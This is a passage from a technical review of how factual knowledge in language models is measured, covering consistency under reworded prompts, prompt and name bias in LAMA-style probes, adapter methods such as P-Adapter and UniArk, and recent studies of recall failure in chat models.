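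Obscure facts are probably not the only reason for BERT's low score on WIKI-UNI, though. BERT-large scores 19.9% on BEAR, where random choice scores 4.7%. Llama 2 13B scores 66.9%, so a balanced test need not produce low scores. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, so the most obvious shortcuts are unlikely to explain Llama's score. A model can also get a question wrong even if it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* attributes errors on less popular facts largely to failed recall.

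Matching the facts in LAMA and WIKI-UNI by how often they appear in BERT's training text would better separate the two explanations for BERT's lower score on WIKI-UNI. For every fact in both sets, researchers would count the sentences in that text that mention both subject and object, and the mentions of each alone. They would then select questions from both sets so that these counts are similar within each relation, while keeping LAMA's uneven mix of answers and WIKI-UNI's even one. If BERT still scored much lower on the WIKI-UNI questions, the mix of answers would be the likely reason. If the gap closed, the original difference would have come mostly from WIKI-UNI's harder facts.

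There may be too few suitable questions to build such a test set. *Under the Influence* (2026) found that, in a training text of 5.6 billion tokens, the subject and object appeared together more than ten times for only 601 of BEAR's 7,731 facts. Matching how often the objects appear is also hard, since the most common answers in LAMA tend to be well-known places.

A simpler check, which needs no new questions, would be to compare how often BERT predicts "Paris" for people born there and for everyone else. If the rates were 60% and 55%, most of its correct answers about people born in Paris would probably be guesses. If they were 60% and 5%, BERT would have to be using something about the person, though this could still be the name.

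Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) use a related control with newer models in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They start the model's reply with the first token of either the right answer or a wrong answer of the same type and prior probability, focusing on cases where the right token was not among the model's own top candidates. The models continue the right start more confidently. A preference for common answers can't explain this, because both starts were equally likely beforehand.

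## The same fact asked in different words

A model that has stored Dante's birthplace should give the same city for "Dante was born in ..." and "Dante is originally from ...". Researchers can test whether a correct answer reflects stored knowledge by rewording the question. BERT often fails this test, and current chat models fail it on some questions they answered correctly in the original wording.

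If a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, its first answer may have been a guess, or it may hold the fact but fail to retrieve it under the new wording. Most rewording tests can't distinguish between these explanations. The few designed to do so suggest that failed retrieval is common in the largest recent models, though probably less common than the headline figures imply.

### Measuring consistency

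Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, define consistency as the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. Suppose a model answers five wordings of one question with A, A, A, B and B. Five wordings make ten pairs. Three pairs match on A and one matches on B, so the consistency is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. In general, if n wordings produce the answer a on n_a occasions,

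consistency = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If A is the right answer, precision over the five wordings is 0.6. If B is right, it is 0.4, and if neither is right, it is zero. Consistency is 0.4 in all three cases, because it does not depend on whether the answers are true.

To apply this measure, the researchers built ParaRel, a set of 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations. They kept the correct rewordings from LPAQA, took others from Wikipedia sentences and wrote some themselves. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that have one right answer per subject, since two answers to "Greece shares a border with ..." can both be correct. They also restricted each model to the relation's known answers, so it could not fail by predicting an ordinary word instead of an answer.

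| Model | Right with LAMA's template | Consistency | Right with every template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

A program that always gives the most common answer is consistent, so consistency alone is not evidence of a stored fact. A model can also be consistently wrong about one subject. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger under three different wordings, although the product's name contains the right answer. Among facts that BERT-large got wrong with every template, 48.1% of the pairs of answers still matched, not much lower than the 65.2% for facts it got right at least once.

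Inconsistency is more informative than consistency, at least about how fragile an answer is. For the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw, BERT-large completed "was born in" with Amsterdam, which is correct, but "is native to" with Madagascar. The second phrase often describes plants and animals, which may explain the answer. Consistency was 92% for capitals but 44% for owners of companies and products. Even when two templates had the same main words and grammatical structure, and differed only in details such as tense or word order, BERT-large's answers matched 78.7% of the time.

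BERT-large answered 29.5% of these facts correctly with every template and 65.7% with at least one. The first figure probably understates how many of these facts the model holds, since one awkward template is enough to fail a fact. The second is probably too high, because eight or nine templates allow eight or nine chances to guess correctly. A model that guessed independently from ten equally likely cities for each of eight templates would be right at least once 57% of the time. BERT's guesses are not independent, so luck helps it less than this.

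Elazar and colleagues also tried to train BERT-base to be more consistent. If Q_n and Q_m are its probabilities for the possible answers under two wordings, the training penalises the difference between them:

KL(Q_n‖Q_m) + KL(Q_m‖Q_n)

They combined this penalty with ordinary gap-filling on the templates, trained on three relations and tested on 25 others. Consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0%, and the share of facts right with every template rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Without the gap-filling, consistency reached 80.8% but accuracy collapsed from 45.6% to 16.9%, below the score for always giving the commonest answer. (A later section covers a method that evens out wordings by training an adapter and leaving the model itself unchanged.)

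Other researchers have since extended ParaRel. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) introduces a corrected version that is still restricted to single-answer relations and known answers. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translates the templates into 45 languages and finds that models are much less consistent in languages other than English.

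### Changing the prompt or the subject's name

A year after publishing WIKI-UNI, Cao, Lin and colleagues measured how much wording alone can change a LAMA score (*Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, 2022). They wrote at least five equivalent prompts for each of 32 relations and tested four models. On the relation for languages spoken, BERT-large scored 3.90% with one prompt and 65.44% with another. Facebook's BART-large ranged from 0.22% to 71.94%.

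That relation is an extreme case, but the average differences are large too:

| Model | LAMA's prompt | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 39.1% | 23.5% | 46.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 32.3% | 15.6% | 41.4% |
| BART-large | 27.7% | 16.2% | 38.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 24.2% | 11.2% | 33.5% |

On more than 70% of the relations, scores from the best and worst prompts differed by over ten points, which is more than most of the gaps between models. The models' ranking changed with the prompt on 31 of the 32 relations. When the relation was the owner of a product or company, three different models ranked first and three different models ranked last across four prompts.

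Some of the difference in scores between prompts has little to do with facts. Unlike Elazar and colleagues, Cao and colleagues did not limit BERT to known answers, and it completed one question about a birthplace with "town". A prompt that scores 3.90% on languages may score so low because it doesn't make BERT likely to answer with a language. Earlier experiments by Cao and colleagues with solved examples had shown how much of a bad prompt's shortfall can come from answers of the wrong type.

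In another test, the prompt stayed the same and only the subject's name changed. BERT-large gives Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". It answers Beijing for "China" and Bangkok for "Cathay", an old name for China. It gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Vienna when the prompt uses his full name and Berlin when it uses only his surname, and both answers are wrong.

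The researchers collected up to five names for each subject and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. The average was below 40% for all four models. This is a demanding test because the prediction has to stay the same for every name. If each new name left it unchanged 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 41% of predictions would stay the same through four changes. Some of the names are also rare or ambiguous. A model that fails on "Cathay" may have stored the capital of China but not the fact that Cathay is China.

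### A causal account of the bias

Cao and colleagues explain these results with a causal diagram like the one for co-occurrence in an earlier section. Researchers want to measure the model's effect on the score. In the diagram, one arrow runs from the model to the combination of model and prompt, and another runs from there to the score. But three other paths also connect the model and the score, and each can distort a comparison between models.

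People's habits of expression shape both the text that models are trained on and the prompts that researchers write. A model tends to do better with a prompt whose phrasing resembles its own training text. If "is owned by" suits BERT and "belongs to" suits GPT-2, the choice of prompt can decide which model appears to store more knowledge. Cao and colleagues call this prompt preference bias.

The same habits determine what people call things, which leads to "instance verbalization bias". One model's training text may mostly use "the U.S." and another's "America". A test that uses only one of these names favours the model whose training text used it more often.

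Finally, the choice of facts can favor one model over another. LAMA's facts come from Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training text but not of GPT-2's. Cao and colleagues call the resulting distortion sample disparity bias. To measure it, they trained both models further on 99,000 sentences, varying the mix of web text and Wikipedia passages that accompany LAMA's facts. With only the Wikipedia passages, the medium-sized GPT-2 rose from 22.6% to 33.1% and BERT-large from 39.1% to 42.5%, so the gap between them shrank from 16.5 points to 9.4. With only web text, BERT-large fell to 33.1%.

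This last effect is a bias if the question is whether BERT's design is better at learning facts than GPT-2's, and anyone asking that has to remove it. A factual probe of BERT alone doesn't need to correct for it, because a model acquires facts by training on text that states them.

As a remedy, Cao and colleagues propose averaging the score over prompts and names, using the same adjustment formula as the earlier study of co-occurrence. Nobody can list every valid prompt and name, so they drew a sample and gave each combination equal weight. They then ranked eight models on 1,000 random selections of 20 relations. The most frequent ranking came up 25.5% of the time with LAMA's own prompts and names, 5.5% with a random prompt and name on each run, and 68.5% with averaging.

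Averaging makes comparisons steadier, but the average may be no closer to what the model has stored. If every wording of a question about birthplaces makes "London" more likely, the average will be biased toward "London" too. Averaging over names also doesn't change which facts are in the test, so a model trained on Wikipedia should keep its advantage on LAMA.

### Rewording questions for chat models

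Newer models have the same problem in some form, and so do the methods for detecting what they don't know. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods and found that just shuffling the answer options could reduce a method's agreement with itself to around 40%. Different methods also often disagreed about whether the same model knew an answer.

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, went looking for the wordings that do the most damage. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to reword questions so that another model gets them wrong. Training first rewards rewordings that keep the meaning and differ from one another. It then adds a reward for causing an error:

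reward = R_meaning + R_diversity + R_error, or zero if the answer stays right

R_error is 1 for a partly right answer and 2 for a wrong one. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether the meaning has changed, and the reward is zero if it has.

The table gives results for SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions. Yu and colleagues tested each model only on the questions it had answered correctly in their original form.

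| Model | Right on the original question | Wrong after one rewording | Wrong after at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21.3% | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.4% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 9.9% | 26.0% |

Two features of the test push these failure rates up. One is that it retests only the questions the model got right the first time. Suppose a model has stored the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and guesses the other 40, with a one-in-four chance of being right under each wording. It will get about 70 right with the original wording and about 70 right after rewording. But a test that follows only the original 70 will find seven or eight new errors, a failure rate of about 11%, because some of the lucky guesses turn out wrong the second time. About as many wrong guesses turn out right, but the test leaves those out.

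This could in principle account for all of GPT-5's 9.9%. A fairer measure is accuracy on reworded versions of all the questions, including those the model first got wrong. Yu and colleagues report this for Qwen3-8B, which answered 24.5% of the questions correctly when the rewordings were close to the originals and 21.2% when they came from Hallucination-R1. The difficult wordings therefore reduced correct answers by about a seventh, whereas the table suggests a loss of a third or more for models of roughly this size.

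The other feature is keeping the worst of five attempts. If a single rewording causes an error with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in k attempts is

1 − (1 − e)^k

For e = 9.9% and k = 5, this is 41%. GPT-5's actual figure is 26.0%, so its errors cluster on certain questions. We would expect this if it knew most of the answers firmly and the rest weakly. The worst of five is a sensible measure for someone worried about a hostile user, but it's a poor estimate of how often an ordinary rewording changes an answer.

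The rewordings are also unusual, because the instructions call for "confusing stylistic patterns" and suggest double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. Some rewordings may change the question's meaning. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 judged that 87.5% of the rewordings kept the meaning, while human annotators who checked a sample of 100 questions accepted 83%. If DeepSeek-V3 approves a few altered questions, these will be overrepresented among the failures. This matters most for GPT-5, because it failed after only 6.2% of single rewordings on that test.

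The special training seems to matter less than the instructions. Given the same instructions without the training, DeepSeek-V3 reworded TruthfulQA questions in ways that made Qwen2.5-7B fail 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% for Hallucination-R1. With five attempts, the two did about equally well.

Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on difficult rewordings paired with the right answers. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every rewording (up to eight per question) rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one fell from 38.3% to 35.4%. They infer that the model became more consistent on questions it could already answer, without learning many new facts. This is plausible, but a model that settled on one guess per question would also gain on the first measure and lose on the second. The training questions also came from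 the same collection as the test questions, which may have taught the model which answers are common. On PopQA, where this is less of a concern, the gain on the first measure was smaller, from 3.8% to 8.1%.

### Misleading context

A test can also keep the question's wording and change the context around it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, accuracy fell to 33.8%. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union until several other "agents" in the conversation agreed on Jacob Palis.

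Thirty identical answers to one question are therefore weak evidence that a model will keep that answer when other speakers disagree. But a model that gives in to a unanimous group may still have stored the right answer. Training to be helpful may lead it to defer to other speakers, much as a misprime can suppress an answer without erasing it.

Xu and colleagues suggest looking at related facts as well. A model that knows about Viana's career in general should be harder to mislead about one of his posts. Their score multiplies the rate of right answers on the target question q by the geometric mean of the rates on m related questions:

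score = p(q) × (p(q₁) × p(q₂) × ... × p(q_m))^(1/m)

They tested this on 2,000 facts with about eight related questions each, again keeping only facts the model always got right. In one test, where other agents put pressure on the model, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the third of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% on the third with the lowest. Three other models showed a similar difference. So related questions add information that repeating the same question doesn't provide. The effect is moderate, though, and accuracy fell even on the best-supported facts.

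The researchers also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had got wrong. Training on many rewordings of each fact brought accuracy to 92.4%, but accuracy averaged only 30.9% under misleading context. Practice with different wordings evidently didn't protect the new facts from other kinds of disturbance. Another method, which trained the model to keep its answer whatever text came before the question, brought accuracy to 93.0% and averaged 60.6% under misleading context. However, a model that ignores misleading text may also ignore a justified correction.

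### Answers that a model recognises but does not produce

So far, this report has treated a model's failure on a reworded question as evidence against stored knowledge. Petroni and colleagues' lower-bound argument allows another explanation, that the model stores the fact but can't retrieve it from that wording. Testing this explanation requires evidence, independent of the failed question, that the model stores the fact.

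*Inside-Out* looks for such evidence in a model's internal activations. It measures knowledge of a fact by comparing right answers with wrong ones. If S(q, a) is any score that the model provides for answer a to question q, then

K = share of pairs (right answer, wrong answer) in which S is higher for the right one

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer, or internal. For the internal score, the researchers trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct answer if it was missing.

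One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Google's Gemma 2 9B strongly favoured BMW, which makes an engine called the B58. Its probabilities of generating each answer ranked only three of the eight pairs correctly. The classifier ranked all eight correctly and put "Volvo Buses" at the top, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

On average, the internal score measured 40% more knowledge than the best external score, ranging from 14% more for Llama 3 8B to 57% more for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never generated it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1% and generated no other correct version of it.

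This is fairly good evidence that a model can hold information about an answer that it almost never gives. The model was extremely unlikely to generate these answers, so the classifier was not simply favouring the most likely ones. But it might still use other cues, since the added answer is always a real company or person from Wikidata, while many of the sampled ones may be garbled or invented, and "Volvo Buses" shares a word with the question. The experiment also used only one wording per question. Another wording might have produced some of the answers that 1,000 attempts with the same wording did not.

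### Facts not encoded and facts not recalled

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also tests closed models, so it relies only on the models' answers. The Google researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson co-founded the Scottish band Love and Money, and asked about each in several ways. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to Paterson's name and either let it continue the text or added a question at the end. To test whether the model knew the fact, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist and two, in reverse, asked for the band. In each pair, one question was close to Wikipedia's wording and the other was more conversational.

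The model answers each question eight times, and g(q) is the share of gradable answers that are correct. The two definitions are

encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the passage

known: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it

A fact that is encoded but not known counts as a recall failure. The table also shows how many facts remain recall failures when the model can reason in writing before it answers.

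| Model | Encoded | Encoded but not recalled directly | Still not recalled after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 25.8% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 33.7% | 12.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 40.2% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9% | 32.5% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 13.0% |

The researchers conclude that the largest models have stored nearly all of these facts, and that their errors come mostly from failing to recall them. M, as defined in the first section, would be large, at about 26 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 34 for GPT-5.

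Part of that gap follows from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of the facts would count as encoded and only 66% as known, even if the passage made no difference. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because results on different questions about the same fact are surely related.

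Most of this problem goes away if we count only the two questions that ask for the same answer as the passage. GPT-5 answered both correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded. For the other 17% or so, it could complete the fact from the passage but failed at least once to name Paterson, or his equivalent, when asked. This is still a substantial failure of recall, but only half as large as the headline figure.

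The passage, which averages 116 words, could also help a model guess by narrowing the answer down considerably. The researchers had another model remove facts that looked guessable, and Gemma 3 1B's low score shows that the passages don't make the answers obvious to a weak model. A stronger model might infer more from the same text. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with Wikipedia passages about events after a model's training ended. The model would have to infer any correct answers from those passages, so subtracting its score on them from its original score would give a better estimate of how many facts it has stored.

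Models have more trouble recalling rare facts, even when they have encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least popular fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most popular pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least popular. Earlier studies often took errors about obscure subjects as a sign that the model had never learned the facts. For the largest models, missing knowledge now looks like a smaller part of the explanation.

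Reverse questions are also harder. GPT-5 recalled 74% of its encoded facts when asked for the band, compared with 82.9% when asked for the bassist. The difference disappears with multiple-choice questions, where nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse version. The August 2026 summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* takes this to mean that the model has the link in both directions and fails only to recall it. But a model given four bands to choose from could also find the answer by recalling who played bass in each, which requires the link in only one direction, or by merely associating "Paterson" with "Love and Money".

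Wording had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests. This need not contradict the other studies in this section, because the tests compare a model's overall success with formal and conversational questions. If a model missed 100 facts with one wording and a different 100 with the other, the totals would be equal even though consistency was poor. The result does suggest that these two natural styles are about equally hard for current models. By contrast, the rewordings in *Hallucination-R1* were deliberately confusing, and some of BERT's templates barely worked as questions.

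Reasoning before answering helps most where direct recall is weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 points for the least popular pages and 11.3 points for the most popular. It also made models trained to reason give the right answer more consistently across repeated attempts, which would not happen if it only produced a greater variety of guesses. When the larger Gemma 3 models were only prompted to think step by step, they were more likely to give the right answer at least once but gave it less consistently.

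The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, has about three times as many parameters as BERT-large but encoded only one fact in seven. BERT will have stored a larger share of LAMA's facts, which are mostly simpler than the study's. But smaller models lack many more facts, so their changed answers are more likely to have been guesses. Asking about similar subjects could test whether a particular answer was a guess. If BERT also places other people with Dutch names in Amsterdam under the wording that worked for Adriaan Pauw, it probably never stored his birthplace.

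## One method tested on new prompts, new answers and typing errors

Retraining BERT can make its answers more consistent, but it also changes the network whose knowledge a probe is meant to measure. Newman and colleagues instead kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained a small separate network, called a P-Adapter, that converts each question into a form BERT answers better. They then tested it separately on questions with templates not used in training, with a different mix of answers from the training examples, and with typing errors.

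The best adapter that needs only the question raised BERT-base's score from 15.7% to 42.5%. With this adapter, the score barely fell on new templates, but it fell by about a quarter with typing errors and by more than half on the new mix of answers. The drop on new answers can't be entirely due to the adapter overfitting to answers that were common in its training examples, because BERT loses an equally large share of its score on the new answers without an adapter.

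### How a P-Adapter works

BERT begins by looking up a vector for each token of a prompt p. Call this sequence of vectors e(p). Normally it goes straight to BERT's first attention layer, where information starts to move between positions. A P-Adapter f sits between these two steps and replaces e(p) with a new sequence. Training adjusts f, but not BERT, to raise

P_BERT(right answer | f(e(p)))

on the example questions. OptiPrompt also gives BERT tuned vectors, but it has a separate set for each relation, so someone has to specify which relation a question is about. A P-Adapter has to work this out from the wording. It needs only questions and their answers for training, and only the question when someone uses it.

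Newman and colleagues built two versions that meet this condition. The Rewrite adapter reads the prompt's vectors in both directions with a small recurrent network and outputs a new vector for every position, so BERT receives none of the original vectors. The Prefix adapter condenses what it reads into nine vectors, g(e(p)), and places them in front of the original prompt:

input to BERT = [g(e(p)); e(p)]

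BERT therefore still receives every word of the question unchanged.

The baseline is BERT with the plain prompt and no adapter. The researchers also tested an "oracle", which receives the relation as a label. It discards the question's wording and places nine vectors, tuned for that relation, around the subject's name and the gap:

input to BERT = [v₁ v₂ v₃; subject; v₄ v₅ v₆; gap; v₇ v₈ v₉]

### What each test set changes

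The training facts are those Shin and colleagues used to tune AutoPrompt, and none appear in the tests. The templates come from LAMA, LPAQA and ParaRel. Newman and colleagues also used a program to create variants of the ParaRel templates by substituting words, then filtered the variants by hand. This gave them about 81 templates per relation, half for training and half for the test on new templates.

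They measured performance without any such change by putting LAMA's facts into the training templates. For the test on new answers, they replaced LAMA's facts with those of WIKI-UNI, where every answer within a relation is equally common. This changes the proportions of the answers, though many of the answers are not new. For the test on typing errors, they used LAMA's facts again and put at least one error into each training template, which would give prompts like "Dante was bprn in ...".

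| BERT-base | Training templates | New templates | New mix of answers | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 15.7% | 15.7% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| Rewrite | 25.8% | 24.7% | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| Prefix | 42.5% | 41.5% | 19.3% | 32.6% |
| Oracle | 49.6% | 49.6% | 23.8% | 49.6% |

BERT-base scored 31.1% with LAMA's own templates, about twice the baseline here. This baseline is probably lower mainly because it averages over dozens of templates per relation, many of which work poorly with BERT. For some wordings of the question about Iraq's capital, BERT answered "She", "It" or a closing bracket. Part of the adapters' gain must therefore come from getting BERT to give the right type of answer.

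### New answers: similar losses with and without training

A loss can be measured in points or as a share of the original score:

loss in points = before − after

share lost = (before − after) / before

The two measures can rank systems differently, as they do here.

| BERT-base | Lost on the new mix of answers | Lost to typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 8.8 points (56%) | 6.5 points (41%) |
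| Rewrite | 18.0 points (70%) | 9.1 points (35%) |
| Prefix | 23.2 points (55%) | 9.9 points (23%) |
| Oracle | 25.8 points (52%) | 0 |

On the new answers, the Prefix adapter and the baseline lose almost the same share of their original scores. The adapter loses far more points, but the baseline started at 15.7% and couldn't have lost 23. Since the baseline had no training examples to overfit to, the adapter's larger point loss isn't good evidence that it overfitted. The shares are also close for the two larger models in the study. BERT-large loses 53% without an adapter and 52% with Prefix, and RoBERTa-large loses 56% and 54%.

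Rewrite's lead over the baseline shrinks from 10.1 points to 0.9, as we would expect if it had mostly learned to favour common answers. When tested on the new answers, it is wrong over 92% of the time, but its answers to differently worded prompts still match in 45.6% of pairs, so it often repeats the same wrong answer. Prefix still leads the baseline by 12.4 points, down from 26.8, and a preference for common answers can't explain that remaining lead.

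The baseline's own drop in score has several possible causes. BERT favours some answers even without tuning, and WIKI-UNI's facts are probably harder than LAMA's. The balance between relations also differs between the two datasets. Newman and colleagues average over questions instead of relations, so the seven relations that make up over half of WIKI-UNI have a large effect on the score. If BERT does badly on those, its score will fall even if the mix of answers makes no difference.

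Prefix may still overfit to some extent, because losses of similar percentages can have different causes. The adapter could also have learned cues from names, as Zhong and colleagues' Naive Bayes classifier did, and these cues would still work on WIKI-UNI. For instance, the adapter answers "Tokyo" for 95% of the wordings of a question about where Akihiko Saito died, although he died in Iraq. Training the adapter on a copy of BERT with random parameters would show how much it can learn from the examples alone.

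### Typing errors: more points, but a smaller share

Newman and colleagues note that typing errors in the template lower Prefix's score by more points (9.9) than the baseline's (6.5). But Prefix loses a smaller share of its score, 23% compared with 41% for the baseline. Even with typing errors, Prefix scores twice as high as the baseline does without them.

The loss in points shows how many more answers per hundred will be wrong if users type carelessly. The loss as a share of the original right answers is more useful for judging how fragile a system's right answers are, because it allows for how many there were to lose. Neither measure shows how many individual answers changed, since new right answers offset some of the lost ones.

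The test has an important gap because all the errors are in the template. A system that ignored the template completely would pass perfectly. A prompt like "Dante was bprn in ..." still contains "Dante", so any answer that depends mainly on the name can survive, whether it is a stored fact or a guess.

### Robustness by design

The oracle is such a system. It scores 49.6% on the original questions, the new templates and the templates with typing errors, and its consistency is 100%, because BERT receives the same input in all three cases. These results don't show what BERT has stored, since the oracle would be just as consistent if BERT's parameters were random.

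Newman and colleagues also tested a version that has to infer the relation from the question's wording. A classifier reads the question, chooses one of the 41 relations, and passes the subject to the tuned prompt for that relation. This version loses much of the robustness of the oracle, which is given the relation. The classifier is right about 99% of the time on the training templates, 81% on new ones and 61% on templates with typing errors. The system's precision falls accordingly, from 48.8% on the training templates to 41.8% on new ones and 33.1% on those with typing errors.

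These figures also suggest that the system gets the right answer from the wrong prompt roughly 8% of the time, assuming that misclassified questions are no harder than the others. This can happen because, for example, some people die where they were born. To get the estimate, suppose that the system, like the oracle, is right 49.6% of the time when the classifier chooses correctly. With typing errors, the 61% of questions classified correctly then contribute about 30 points (0.61 × 49.6) to its accuracy. The remaining three points must come from the other 39% of questions, so about 8% of those are answered correctly. The figures for new templates give the same estimate.

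The classifier-based system answered "French" for every wording of the prompt about which language the film director Guy Maddin speaks, so it was fully consistent but wrong. The Prefix adapter gave the correct answer, "English", for 89.3% of the wordings and "French" for 9.3%. Adding a training penalty for inconsistent answers raised the adapter's consistency under typing errors from 45.2% to 50.7%, but its precision stayed at 32.6%.

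Unlike the oracle, the Prefix adapter uses the prompt's wording, so its small loss on new templates is more informative than the oracle's zero. But the new templates come from the same pools as the training ones, and many templates differ from one another by only a word or two, so a new template may be a near-copy of one from training. They can't all be near-copies, though, because the classifier misclassifies almost a fifth of them.

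### How much the subject matters

Rewrite scores much lower than Prefix. To find out which of the original vectors BERT needs, Newman and colleagues trained new versions of Rewrite that left certain vectors unchanged. Keeping the vectors for the subject's name raised precision by 13 points, while keeping the vector for the gap made little difference.

They then found a way to get most of this benefit without having to mark the subject in each question. They mixed the original vectors with the rewritten ones:

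f(p) = α e(p) + (1 − α) f_rewrite(e(p))

Setting α = 1 gives the baseline, and α = 0 gives the original Rewrite adapter. An equal mix of the two worked best and did better than keeping the vectors for both the subject and the gap.

Newman and colleagues argue that the importance of the subject qualifies Cao and colleagues' "guided guessing" account. The two findings are compatible because the prompt can determine which answers BERT ranks highly overall, while the subject often determines which of them ranks first.

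The reply is only partial, because the subject's vectors also encode the spelling of the name. If BERT guesses Italian cities as birthplaces for people with Italian names, damaging the names will lower its score just as it would if BERT had stored the birthplaces. The researchers ran this experiment only on LAMA's facts, where such guesses often succeed. Repeating it on questions whose answers can't be guessed from the names would be a better test of stored facts.

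### Templates from a different source

In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) tested adapters on templates from a source not used in training. They asked GPT-3.5 for 40 rewordings of each LAMA template, including five with at most seven words and five with more than 15, and removed unsuitable ones by hand. The resulting set, ParaTrex, has 1,526 templates for 40 relations, an average of 38 each. Eleven people checked a sample and accepted 92% of its templates as true rewordings.

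Their method, UniArk, uses a different kind of adapter. It adds small trainable components inside BERT's layers, with a separate set for each relation, and trains them on LAMA's single template. UniArk also includes two measures against bias. One hides the subject or the object and rewards BERT for spreading its probabilities evenly over the top k candidates. The measure of evenness is the entropy

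H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

which is highest when all the candidates are equally likely. The other combines BERT's probabilities for three versions of each question: the plain one, one that starts with "It is true that" and one that starts with "It is false that". The last two have opposite weights, so an answer gains if BERT finds it likelier after "true" than after "false".

The table shows F1 scores for BERT-large. For each answer, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when that answer is correct. Yang and colleagues use a version that counts rare answers as much as common ones. The last column shows how often the model is right when the subject is hidden.

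| BERT-large | LAMA's template | ParaRel | ParaTrex | Right with the subject hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 20.7 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 4.2% |
| Adapter alone | 32.1 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 12.8% |
| UniArk | 32.1 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 0.04% |
| All parameters tuned | 30.9 | 29.3 | 28.5 | 13.1% |

The plain adapter loses 23% of its score on ParaTrex, while Newman and colleagues' Prefix adapter lost only 2% on new templates, probably partly because Prefix had trained on dozens of templates per relation from the same pools. But the untuned model loses 31% on ParaTrex, so ParaTrex's templates must suit BERT worse than LAMA's do, which may explain some of the plain adapter's loss.

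UniArk loses only 13%. Its ParaTrex score fell from 28.0 to 25.3 when the researchers removed the "true" and "false" versions, and to 26.9 when they removed the reward for evenness, so the extra versions account for most of the gain. Also training on up to five ParaTrex templates made hardly any difference. Retraining all of BERT's parameters gave a slightly higher score on new templates than UniArk, but changes the model much more.

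The drop from 12.8% to 0.04% in the last column shows that UniArk can no longer guess the answer from the template alone. This is partly a direct result of training, which rewards the model for having no preference when the subject is missing. The model could learn to recognise a missing subject and still favour common answers when the subject is present. The unchanged F1 score on LAMA's template doesn't rule this out, because this version of F1 gives little credit for guessing common answers. Testing UniArk on WIKI-UNI would be more informative.

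Some of the remaining errors are acceptable answers that the test counted as wrong because it listed only one of several right answers. Yang and colleagues looked at 50 supposed errors about official languages and found that 21 were acceptable, such as Finnish for the Finnish city of Turku.

### Misspelled names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the subject's name, which neither of the studies above changes. They used Wikipedia's redirects, which send readers from an alternative or mistaken title, such as "Christian Ronaldo", to the right article. This gave them 15,888 pairs of questions with the same answer, 2,884 of which involve a common error such as a misspelling, wrong capital letters or an incorrect name.

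They tested 13 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-30B and Llama 3.1 8B. All of them got some questions right under one name and wrong under the other. Changes in accents, punctuation or accepted spelling had the least effect, and alternative names and abbreviations had the most. Common errors generally fell in between. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, correctly gave Stan Coveleski's occupation as baseball player, but answered "actor" when the name was spelled "Covaleski".

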